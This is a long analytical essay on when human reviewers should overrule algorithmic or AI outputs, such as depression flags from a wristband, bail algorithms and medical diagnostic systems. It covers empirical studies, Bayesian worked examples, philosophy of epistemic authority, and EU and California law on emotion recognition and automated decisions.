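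Comparing judges can help if courts assign cases at random. Suppose a more lenient judge receives a similar group of 100 and releases 90, of whom 27 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the stricter one would, the 50 extra people account for 19 of the 27, a rate of 38 per cent. That would mean the stricter judge had picked out safer defendants to release. If the extra 50 had missed court at a rate of 20 per cent, the same as the people the stricter judge released, the stricter judge would have done no better than chance. Angelova and colleagues used a more elaborate method based on differences between judges. It still relies on assumptions about how judges differ, so their percentages are estimates.

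Hiring raises the same difficulty, because a firm never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could see the results and still hire whom they liked. Workers hired after the firms began testing stayed in their jobs about 15 per cent longer than those hired before. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often hired against the test's advice ended up with workers who left sooner on average, although a manager may have had a good reason for a particular exception.

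Laboratory studies allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers already know the right answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Compared with the better of the two alone, combinations tended to do worse in decision tasks and better in tasks where people created something, such as a text. They also tended to do better when the people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed the people.

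This makes sense if people find it hard to tell which outputs to reject. A reviewer who performs worse than the system and has no good way to spot its errors will reject many correct outputs along with the wrong ones.

The lung trial from 2026 appears to be an example. Judging by its counts, the pathologists were right in about 83 per cent of cases when working alone and 91 per cent with the AI, while the AI's own output was right in nearly 98 per cent. With the AI's help, the pathologists still made 460 errors, although the AI made only 120. They therefore gave a wrong diagnosis in at least 340 cases where the AI had shown them the right one. In this trial, too much resistance to the AI's advice caused far more errors than automation bias did.

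In the knee experiment, by contrast, clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. The AI alone was right in 91 per cent of cases, the clinicians alone in 87 per cent, and the two together in 96 per cent. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding standard for human oversight. One possible reason is that the clinicians and the AI tended to make different mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians alone were right in 77 per cent of cases, so they often had a correct answer of their own to keep. The researchers had also shown them how reliable the AI was at each level of confidence, which many products don't do.

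### Overruling a reading that nobody can check

When call-centre software labels an agent angry and the agent's manager disagrees, there may never be evidence to show who was right. A court, by contrast, eventually learns whether a released defendant came back, and a surgeon can look at the ligament. Without such evidence, the manager can't learn from his mistakes, and the company can't tell whether he is one of the few reviewers whose overrides improve on the system. A high override rate could mean that he is stubborn or that the software is bad.

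According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. If so, they would probably defer a great deal to readings of emotion, for which there is no check.

But the most direct evidence about an inner state points the other way. Loconte and colleagues showed people an AI model's verdicts on whether statements were true or false. Participants followed an accurate model more than an inaccurate one, but the more confident the model was, the more they departed from its verdicts, especially when it judged that someone had lied. Their changes either reduced accuracy or made no difference. This was partly because they overestimated how well people can detect lies. They may also have resisted because calling someone a liar is unpleasant, unlike sending a patient for a second opinion.

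Nurses may not treat depression scores the same way. Jodie's friend gave in to a graph of her skin conductance as soon as he saw it. The article on psychologists warns about automation bias, but it supports the warning with a trial of physicians who used a language model for diagnosis, which is quite different from judging a wristband score against a patient's own account.

Human reviewers might do better with inner states than they do with bail, because they can ask the person about them. While a radiologist can't find out what a mammogram shows by asking the patient, the nurse can ask his patient how she has been sleeping and why. If the software never received her answer, the nurse has the kind of extra information that distinguished the best judges. He could also misuse it by believing patients he likes and doubting the others.

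For depression, at least, a clinic could check whether the nurse's judgement adds useful information to the band's flags. It could pick a random sample of the flagged patients he decided not to refer and offer them the same psychiatrist's assessment that referred patients get. If 5 per cent of them turned out to be depressed, compared with 50 per cent of the flagged patients he did refer, his judgement would be adding useful information. If the two rates were about the same, he would be doing no better with his overrides than most of the judges. The clinic's ordinary records aren't enough for this check, because only patients he refers are assessed. Each needless referral will show up there as a mistake, but a depressed patient he wrongly sent home may never appear, so his decisions to overrule a flag will look better than they are.

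## When a reviewer has good reason to overrule

The nurse has to make each decision before anyone knows whether the flag was right, though the clinic may be able to check his decisions months later. The wristband's output is only advice, so he may overrule it whenever he likes. Whether he should overrule it and whether anyone should blame him if he gets it wrong are separate questions.

### Power, justification and excuse

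Suppose three nurses each send home a patient whom the band has flagged. The first asks careful questions, gets convincing answers and concludes that depression is unlikely, but the patient turns out to be depressed. He was justified and needs no excuse, because his reasons were good enough given what he knew and could reasonably have found out. The second dislikes the software and overrules it without asking anything. His patient is well, but he was right only by luck. The third misreads the patient's notes at the end of a double shift, with four minutes for each appointment. Her decision was poor, but she has an excuse, and whoever drew up the schedule deserves much of the blame.

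Official guidance mostly deals with the power to overrule. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) quote recommendations from the World Health Organization, the American Medical Association and others that people should be able to override medical AI. The European Union's AI Act requires something similar. Pozzi and colleagues object that these texts leave users to work out when overriding is right. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that most authors expect physicians to keep their authority and remain responsible, but this also leaves open how physicians should decide.

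Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue in *Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support* that a physician has discretion only because it helps the patient, whereas a patient's autonomy allows her to decide even for bad reasons. A physician therefore may not ignore a tool that would benefit the patient, but may depart from its advice, and sometimes must, if there are arguments that the advice isn't best in her case. By the same reasoning, a patient may decline a referral because she dislikes the receptionist, but the nurse may not withhold one for a reason like that.

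People who follow a wrong output may need an excuse too. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* points out that professional guidance holds clinicians responsible even where they cannot realistically question a system's output. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, suggest that a physician's responsibility may stay the same in such cases while the blame changes. The nurse would still be answerable to the patient for a needless referral, but the patient might have little reason to blame him.

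### Defer, overrule or ask someone else

*Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, by Bjerring and Busch, gives the clearest argument for deferring to a machine. A general practitioner who can't interpret a scan should adopt an expert's view, because the expert knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI system knows more and makes fewer mistakes than the expert, the practitioner should follow the system. Bjerring and Busch are writing about future systems, and the obligation holds only if other things are equal. They mainly conclude that following a system nobody can understand would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which practitioner and patient deliberate together, and that this may be a reason to drop the obligation.

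The argument assumes that the system has more information than even an expert practitioner. This isn't true of the wristband, which has two weeks of pulse and movement data but none of the patient's answers. Bjerring and Busch themselves mention a study of eye scans in which the AI's lead over clinicians shrank considerably once the clinicians had the patient histories and notes they normally use. Berz (2026) points out in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the one using it. But doctors may not know whether they outperform the system. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

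In a footnote, Bjerring and Busch allow that a practitioner's know-how might explain why she "can be excused" from following a superior system. Pozzi and colleagues object that this still treats clinical experience as second-rate. "Excused" also seems the wrong word, because if she knows something relevant from experience that the system lacks, she has a good reason to depart from its advice.

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, make a milder case for deference and see trade-offs in using these systems. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a skin lesion with similar confidence. According to Pozzi and colleagues, they think it would be reasonable to defer to the algorithm because it has probably learned from several experts, while the dermatologist is only one. This argument is good if the experts make different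 mistakes, but it is weaker for depression, where patients may hide the same symptoms from every psychiatrist who labels the data.

The opposite position, that people should overrule outputs they cannot verify, keeps a person in charge but would make the band useless to the clinic. The nurse can't directly verify any flag for depression, so he would have to reject them all. He can't directly verify his own impression of the patient either. It is more sensible to ask for evidence of how often such flags are right, which he can have without seeing inside the software. Human experts can be opaque as well. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* gives the example of an expert who recognises a lesion at a glance and cannot say why, though a colleague can at least be questioned and held to account.

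Overruling can also injure people. Pozzi and colleagues cite the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after someone overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied patients harmed because a human rejected a correct AI output.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a compromise called the rule of disagreement. A physician may go ahead if the AI confirms their diagnosis, but another physician must give an opinion if the AI contradicts it. Two physicians can try to settle a dispute by exchanging reasons, but software doesn't respond to reasons. A physician could change the software's settings until its output matched the diagnosis, but it would then no longer be a check.

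Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague who gives a dissenting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. They argue that the physician in charge shouldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That is reasonable, but if the colleague was usually right, the physician should still become less sure of her own view. The comparison shows that a living person has to answer for the decision. An unexplained opinion can still be evidence, and Kempt and Nagel accept that the AI's output is evidence.

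For depression, the second opinion may not settle much. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed so poorly about major depression that the outcome could depend on who was on duty. The rule also adds a lot of work when there are many false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, a nurse who rightly doubted all 153 mistaken flags would need 153 second opinions. Kempt and Nagel, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, also warn that physicians may look at the AI's diagnosis first and fit their own to it, which would hide any disagreement. One of their remedies is software that responds only after the physician has made a diagnosis.

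Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justification too. Two judges may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and a physician can't tell which if the software is opaque. They argue that if disagreeing with such a system requires another physician, then so does agreeing with it. All 1,000 people in the example would then need a second opinion, and the AI would save no time.

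Agreement between the nurse and the band can mislead. If a patient hides her low mood, a band trained on questionnaires may miss it too, and a nurse who believes her will be even more confident. This doesn't mean that every agreement needs review by another physician. If the nurse and the band tend to make different mistakes, their agreement is good evidence. The clinic could test whether they do by checking a random sample of agreements, as it would with overrides.

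### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Before taking sides, a reviewer can check for a plain error. Kempt and colleagues illustrate this with three breast-cancer cases. In the first, the physician has copied down the wrong treatment history, and the software has the right one. In the second, the software misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints. Someone only has to find and correct the mistake in these two cases. Only the third case is a real disagreement. The software detects early cancer and the physician doesn't, but she can see how it might have reached that result.

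Pozzi and colleagues sort real disagreements further, by whether they concern the evidence, its weight or the values at stake. In their hypothetical example, a 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a blood clot in one of the small arteries of the lung (a pulmonary embolism). Blood thinners are the usual treatment, but this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut, and clinical guidelines don't settle whether so small a clot needs treatment. A system called PE-TER recommends a full dose, while Dr Parker would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

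Dr Parker and PE-TER may disagree because they have different evidence. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and hears about bad experiences with blood thinners, while PE-TER may have little more than the scan. Or they may have the same facts but weigh the earlier bleeding differently. The two plans may also reflect different priorities, even though both are cautious. The full dose guards against another clot, and monitoring without drugs guards against a bleed.

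Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues don't count this as overruling PE-TER, because its advice changed her plan, even though the patient still wouldn't get the dose it recommended. Dr Parker could also repeat a test or look for more evidence, but waiting for another doctor's opinion might take too long. The nurse has more time, so he could give his patient the nine-question form or phone her in a week.

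Pozzi and colleagues understate one reason to overrule in their example. They say PE-TER compares the patient with people who are stable and otherwise healthy. A patient with kidney disease and a history of bleeding is not otherwise healthy, so the recommendation would be for a different kind of patient, and Dr Parker should give it little weight.

They conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement. That is probably right, but reviewers could then justify almost any decision afterwards by saying it depended on the context. A clinic could at least ask reviewers to write down, before the outcome is known, whether they dispute the evidence, its weight or the priorities.

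### Whether a verdict replaces a person's own reasons

If the band were better than the nurse at detecting depression, he might have to set his own reasons aside, or he might only have to weigh the band's flag alongside them. Philosophers disagree about the same question for human authorities.

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her own reasons rather than adding to them. Pozzi and colleagues quote a similar definition by Arnon Keren, in which an authority supplies a "preemptive reason for disregarding other relevant evidence". They reject this model for AI because a system's output usually needs to be weighed against other evidence.

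The case for replacement rests on track records. Suppose a forecasting service is right about rain nine times out of ten and a farmer is right seven times out of ten. If the farmer always follows the service, he will be right nine times out of ten, but he will be right less often if he sometimes follows his own view without being able to tell when it is better.

Jennifer Lackey rejects replacement and treats experts as advisers, whose opinions people should weigh alongside everything else they know. She worries that people who have set their own reasons aside have no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. A supporter of Zagzebski can answer that people may use their own reasons to decide who counts as an authority, but they can't keep checking that decision if they have stopped considering those reasons altogether.

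Whether a reviewer should overrule a result depends a lot on what the result already takes into account. If a weather service used satellite pictures of the clouds over a farm, the farmer shouldn't adjust the forecast when he sees those clouds, because the forecast already includes them. If the forecast is dry and he is standing in the rain, he knows something the service didn't. A nurse reviewing a sensor reading therefore needs to know which information went into it, as well as how accurate it usually is.

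If the nurse does add his own evidence, he still has to choose how to combine it with the algorithm's result. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a method that in effect averages the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities. This is simple, but it doesn't make full use of independent evidence. Suppose the nurse initially puts the chance of depression at 10 per cent, the flag alone would raise it to 32 per cent, and a separate finding in the interview alone would raise it to 25 per cent. The average is about 29 per cent. But each finding makes depression more likely, so the two together should raise the chance further than either does alone, in this case to about 59 per cent.

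### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who showed how often formulas match or beat experts, also gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. It would be silly to stick with the prediction, however accurate the formula has been before.

If a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, a reviewer can safely overrule it on learning that the person has a broken leg. Anyone can confirm the broken leg, and it makes the trip very unlikely. Broken legs are also so rare that whoever built the formula would have had too few cases to include them. "She seemed cheerful" is a much worse reason to overrule a finding of depression, because two nurses might disagree about it and plenty of depressed people seem cheerful. Seeming cheerful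 is also common enough that researchers could have tested whether including it improves the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that experts who are free to depart from a formula tend to find too many exceptions.

A broken leg could also be the decisive fact when the prediction comes from a wristband. A patient in plaster walks little and may sleep badly, and the software may flag her as depressed because of it. The professor's broken leg made the predicted event unlikely, which philosophers call a rebutting defeater. The patient's is an undercutting defeater, because it only removes the reason for believing the flag. She may still be depressed, perhaps because of the leg. If an undercutting fact makes the flag worthless, the nurse should return to the probability he started with, which is 10 per cent in a clinic where one patient in ten is depressed, rather than assume she is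 not depressed.

### The wristband case in numbers

The nurse initially puts the chance of depression at 10 per cent. With Hehlmann and colleagues' corrected figures, the flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.73 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.3, which raises that chance to about 32 per cent.

He then interviews the patient. She says she hasn't felt low or lost interest in things, and she talks happily about a trip she is planning. Suppose that 27 per cent of depressed patients and 90 per cent of other patients would give answers like these. The likelihood ratio of the answers is 0.27 ÷ 0.90, or 0.3. If they are independent of the flag, the odds of depression are

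1/9 × 0.73/0.17 × 0.3 = 0.143

and the probability is 0.143 ÷ 1.143, or about 12.5 per cent.

Whether that is low enough depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless referral, the nurse should refer the patient only when the chance of a real case is at least 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. This patient's chance is lower, so the nurse should overrule the flag.

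The reviewer will sometimes be wrong. Of the 226 people flagged in the group of 1,000, about 158 would give such answers, and about 20 of those would be depressed. Overruling all 158 flags would spare 138 people a needless appointment but miss 20 who needed one. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless appointment, the 20 missed cases count as 80, which is less than 138. Someone who finds 20 missed cases unacceptable should question that weighting. If a missed case were nine times as bad, the threshold for referral would be 10 per cent, and he should refer her.

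The result also depends on the interview being independent of the flag, meaning that depressed patients give reassuring answers equally often whether or not the band has flagged them, and that the same is true of patients who aren't depressed. Suppose the patient's only reassuring answers are that she sleeps eight hours and walks to work. The band has already measured her sleep and steps, and the software flagged her anyway. If her answers only repeat those measurements, their ratio is 1, the chance stays at 32 per cent, and the nurse should refer her.

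Many interviews will fall somewhere in between, as in the third row of this table.

| What the nurse has to go on | Chance of depression | Decision at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The flag alone | 32% | Refer |
| The flag and an independent interview (ratio 0.3) | 12.5% | Overrule |
| The flag and an interview that partly overlaps with it (ratio 0.6) | 22% | Refer |
| The flag and an interview that only repeats it (ratio 1) | 32% | Refer |
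| The flag and an independent interview (ratio 0.3), where 30% of patients are depressed | 36% | Refer |
| A flag from a faulty sensor, with no interview | 10% | Overrule |

Overlap can also cause the opposite mistake. If the software flagged a patient because of poor sleep and she then tells the nurse that she sleeps badly, he may take this as confirmation when he has only learned the same thing twice.

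In practice, the nurse has to estimate a ratio such as 0.3 himself, and he could easily pick a number that supports what he already wants to do. The clinic could work out better figures from earlier patients, as long as psychiatrists assessed those patients regardless of the nurse's conclusion. Until then, he can use the clinic's break-even ratio of about 0.52 as a rough test, which means his new evidence has to cut the odds of depression nearly in half to justify overruling a flag.

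### Which grounds are good enough

New evidence is usually the best reason to overrule the result. It may come from the interview, a relative or a medical test, and the nurse should ask whether the software could already have used it. The evidence should also be relevant to the decision. For example, a patient may need a different referral if a blood test reveals a thyroid disorder that explains her tiredness and fast pulse.

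Every patient differs in some way from the people in the tests, so being outside the validated population is a good reason to overrule only if the difference plausibly affects the reading. Taking beta blockers, which slow the heart, may well affect it if the software relies on heart rate, while being left-handed probably doesn't. The flag may still be right for a patient on beta blockers, but the nurse no longer knows its likelihood ratio. Starting from a probability of 10 per cent, he needs a ratio of at least 2.25 to reach the 20 per cent threshold. If he has good reason to think the flag is much less informative for this patient than the usual ratio of 4.3, he can set it aside, but he should look for other evidence about her.

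A sensor fault is easier to establish. The strap may have been loose, or the patient's husband may have worn the band for a week. The obvious response is to repeat the measurement, since a faulty reading is not evidence that she is well. In a clinic where 30 per cent of patients are depressed, discarding the flag still leaves her with a 30 per cent chance of being depressed, which is above the referral threshold.

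Sometimes a reading is accurate but measures the wrong thing for the decision. For example, a call-centre manager can't tell from an anger score whether an agent was rude. The manager therefore has a good reason not to act on the score, even without proof that the agent was calm.

A person's own account normally settles how she feels now, but it is only part of the evidence for a diagnosis. How much it counts against a flag for depression also depends on the labels the software learned from. If the software learned to predict scores on the PHQ-9 and flags someone who has just scored 3, far below the cut-off of 10, its prediction was wrong. If it learned from psychiatrists' diagnoses, her low score is strong evidence against the flag but doesn't refute it.

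A recommendation may also contain a value judgement that nobody in the clinic has made. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* notes that most algorithms recommend the treatment that best extends life, while a patient may care more about avoiding pain. The wristband's software has a cut-off, and whoever chose it weighed missed cases against false alarms, perhaps without thinking of it that way. The nurse can accept the 32 per cent and still reject the recommendation if the patient has an unusually strong reason to avoid a referral, such as its possible effect on her work. He should go by her priorities, not his own, for the reason Funer and Wiesing give. If the clinic is short of appointments, it should set a policy for all patients rather than leave each nurse to decide how to ration them.

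Intuition alone is the hardest case. Pozzi and colleagues defend the trained "gut feeling" clinicians develop over years of practice, and a nurse may notice something before he can say what it is. But clinicians often trust such feelings too much, which is one reason formulas do so well against them. Berz argues that under English negligence law, "mere unease" shouldn't excuse a doctor who declines to use a tool recommended by an official body, provided the doctor has adequate information about it. Evidence that the tool is biased or doesn't suit the doctor's patients could justify the refusal.

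A hunch is therefore a good reason to ask another question, but not enough on its own to overrule the result. The nurse could record his hunches before seeing the scores, and the clinic could later compare them with psychiatrists' assessments. If the comparison showed that his hunches reliably halved the odds, they would count as evidence even if he could never explain them.

### Overruling towards harm

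A reviewer who overrules a reading may treat the person more gently or more harshly than the reading suggests. The more harmful decision usually needs stronger evidence.

Suppose one traveller in ten is smuggling, and a lie detector doubles the odds of smuggling when it flags someone and halves them when it clears someone. Under the earlier nine-to-one weighting against false accusations, an officer should accuse a traveller only if the chance of smuggling exceeds 90 per cent. A flag raises the chance to only 18 per cent, so the officer needs no evidence of his own to let a flagged traveller go. If the system clears the traveller, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and the officer would need evidence that multiplies the odds by 162 to justify an accusation.

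Most of that difference comes from the harm of a false accusation. Even without a lie detector, the officer would need evidence that multiplies the odds by 81. The same rule applies in both directions, but overruling a result to take a harmful action requires more evidence because the action itself does.

A safeguard still makes practical sense, because the calculation assumes that the officer judges his own evidence well. He may be prejudiced, and the traveller can't contest a suspicion the officer keeps to himself. The officer should have to state his reasons and get a colleague's agreement before treating anyone more harshly than the reading suggests. Kempt and Nagel's second opinion is better suited to these cases than to every disagreement in a clinic, since these cases should be rare and a mistake can be serious.

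Leniency can do harm too. If a haulage manager tells a driver to ignore a drowsiness warning, other people on the road share the risk. In the clinic, sending a flagged patient home seems lenient only if a referral is mainly a burden. An unwanted referral may be a small burden because she can decline it, but if she is ill, sending her home delays her treatment.

Lenient decisions can also be unfair taken together, even if each seems reasonable. A nurse might believe articulate patients who say they are fine but refer less articulate patients who say the same, although their answers are equally good evidence. The clinic couldn't detect this from any single file. It would have to compare how often the nurse overrules flags for different groups of patients, and how many of the people he sends home in each group turn out to be depressed.

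## What the law lets and requires a reviewer to do

So far, the nurse's power to overrule the wristband has come from the clinic's own rules. Legislators and courts have added rules that the clinic can't change. These govern whether anyone may produce such a reading, when the reading itself counts as the decision, what the reviewer must be able to do with it, and who is responsible for the outcome. The European Union's rules are mainly in the AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the United States, much of the law is state law, including two California statutes of September 2026 that protect employees.

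### Which readings are banned

Under Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, nobody may sell or use an AI system to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 makes no exception for advisory outputs. If a company's software labels a call-centre agent angry in breach of the ban, the manager shouldn't have a label to weigh against the agent's own account.

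Article 3(39) defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice, a heartbeat or a way of walking. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which don't bind the courts, apply this definition to the ban. The ban therefore stops an employer from using software to look for anger in the agent's voice, but not in his emails. The guidelines also extend the ban to recruitment, so in Europe the job candidate rejected over her "enthusiasm" score could have objected that the score was illegal.

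The ban also depends on whose emotions the system reads. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists software that infers callers' anger or satisfaction from their voices as high-risk. Companies may therefore use it if they meet strict duties and other laws allow it. On a single recorded call, a company might lawfully analyse the customer's voice but not the agent's. The draft also lists police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" as high-risk. The Act is therefore far less strict than the absolute ban on police use that Bouchagiar wants.

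Recital 18 of the Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, so a haulage firm can monitor its drivers for drowsiness without breaking the ban. If the firm also used the same camera to label drivers "irritable", it would have to rely on the safety exception. This distinction is useful for road safety but odd as psychology, since other people can't observe pain any more directly than sadness.

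Noting an obvious expression isn't emotion recognition either. In one of the European Commission's examples, a broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. An employer who set staff a quota of smiles could get much of what a mood monitor offers without claiming to know how anyone feels. But under the draft, a company can't avoid the rules by calling anger an "angry attitude". In Europe, a friendliness score like the one Burger King is piloting might or might not count as emotion recognition, depending on whether the software judges tone of voice or counts polite phrases.

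The 2025 guidelines interpret the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. They limit the medical exception to uses such as therapy, and the safety exception to protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft. They treat a system for detecting burnout or depression among staff as illegal, so good intentions alone don't entitle an employer to monitor employees' stress.

The ban could still be justified if these systems became more accurate. Recital 44 of the Act cites their limited reliability, but also their intrusiveness and the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee can't easily refuse a camera her manager wants her to accept, however accurate it is.

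California's AB 1883 takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of activity in the nervous system). The statute isn't limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover the agent's emails as well as his voice. But its definition of an employee doesn't seem to include job applicants.

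AB 1883 has no medical exception, but it allows any tool that an employer uses "to ensure safety". That may cover systems that monitor drivers for fatigue, according to Legal 500's *New California Laws Focus Heavily On AI In The Workplace* (2026). The exception is harder to apply to hospitals. Los Angeles Times' *California Bill Would Bar AI Tools From Reading Workers' Brain Data* (2026), written before the bill became law, describes products that look for burnout in clinicians' voices or faces. A hospital might defend using one to keep exhausted surgeons from operating, but probably not as a general wellness programme. The final text of the law forbids inferring emotions from any signal, so it doesn't support the article's suggestion that tools using only non-neural signals, such as heart rate, would be exempt.

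Penalties are much smaller than in Europe, at up to 500 dollars per violation, though a court may add punitive damages. It is unclear whether employees can sue. National Law Review (2026) reports that they can, but California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that amendments removed this right. The final text assigns enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, although one clause still mentions an employee recovering a penalty. An employee who finds out about an illegal mood monitor may therefore have to persuade an official to act.

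### When advice counts as the decision

Where the law allows a reading, its user may still claim that it only informs a human decision, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The article covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, and permits them only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. According to guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities, a company can't avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" on every output. The guidance requires that the human review be meaningful and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

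The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a probability and that its customers made the decisions. But the referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could demand an explanation of the decision only from the bank, which might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

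The Court didn't say how strong the reliance has to be, and a high rate of agreement with a score doesn't prove strong reliance. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with poor scores. The score changed five decisions if the bank would have refused 90 of those applicants anyway because of their debts, but 75 if it would have refused only 20. The bank could find out by hiding the score from its staff in a random sample of cases, as the clinic could do with the wristband. Article 22 may also change. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU has agreed its position on simplifying data-protection rules, so anyone who relies on the article should check its current wording.

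The AI Act asks a different question, namely what the system is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including emotion recognition, and a system intended for one of them is normally high-risk even if a person makes every decision. Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already finished
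- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions
- prepare for a human assessment

Most advisory readings would fail this test under the European Commission's draft interpretation. Software that sorts scanned visa documents into folders may qualify, but not if it also marks them as "useful" or "less useful". Software that gives a specific evaluation or recommendation about a case doesn't qualify, because it does more than prepare for the assessment. A system that profiles people can't qualify either, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health, behaviour or performance at work. A system that scores people for depression is therefore not exempt, even if a nurse always makes the final decision.

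Under the draft, a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose, even if he can overturn every output. His role matters only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural or preparatory. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft less strictly, to mean that adding a human doesn't help if that person can't actually overturn the output.

The draft isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described it as a draft in mid-November.

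California's SB 947 applies to disciplinary and termination decisions from 1 July 2027 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for such a decision. If it relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision and the employee must receive a written notice. The statute doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might describe a decisive score as one factor among several and skip both steps. This is risky because, once someone has shown in a legal case that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it met its duties.

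Suppose a trucking company in Fresno wants to suspend a driver because a camera has flagged him as drowsy six times in a month. The camera may be legal under the safety exception in AB 1883, but SB 947 forbids the suspension if the flags are the company's only reason. If they are the main reason, someone has to corroborate them, perhaps by checking the driver's record or interviewing a witness.

But the statute also allows the reviewer to use the same data that produced the output. She could catch an error by watching the six video clips and seeing that the driver was squinting into the sun, but she would learn nothing new by only rereading the camera's eyelid measurements. National Law Review advises comparing the output with at least one other source and says that a manager who only reads a score and signs off has corroborated nothing. This is good advice, but it goes beyond what the statute's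 text requires.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4), those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and stop the system if necessary. Under point (d), they must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

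Article 14 requires that a reviewer be able to overrule the output, but it doesn't set out when he should. He uses that power whether he overrules a flag because the strap was loose or because he likes the patient. If he accepts every output, the provider is still not in breach of the article, provided he could have overruled them. The article also contains a warning against relying on the output too much but none against relying on it too little, which is the mistake most of the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study made.

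Under SB 947, an employer may not use an output to discipline or dismiss anyone if the employer can't corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer's conclusion therefore has a legal effect, which it doesn't have under Article 14. The rule stops a doubtful output from harming an employee, but it doesn't stop a manager from ignoring an output that would have helped the employee. That fits the earlier argument that harsher decisions need stronger evidence. However, the employer chooses the reviewer, who may hesitate to call the company's own software misleading.

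Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as a wanted person's face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. This stronger safeguard doesn't apply to emotion recognition, which is in a different point of Annex III, so the Act lets one person act alone on an anger score.

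There is a case for treating identifying a person differently from reading their emotions. Two people can each compare a face with a photograph, and someone can later check who the person was. Two managers who agree that an agent sounded angry may just share the same wrong impression, though a second person could still notice that the first had no reasons.

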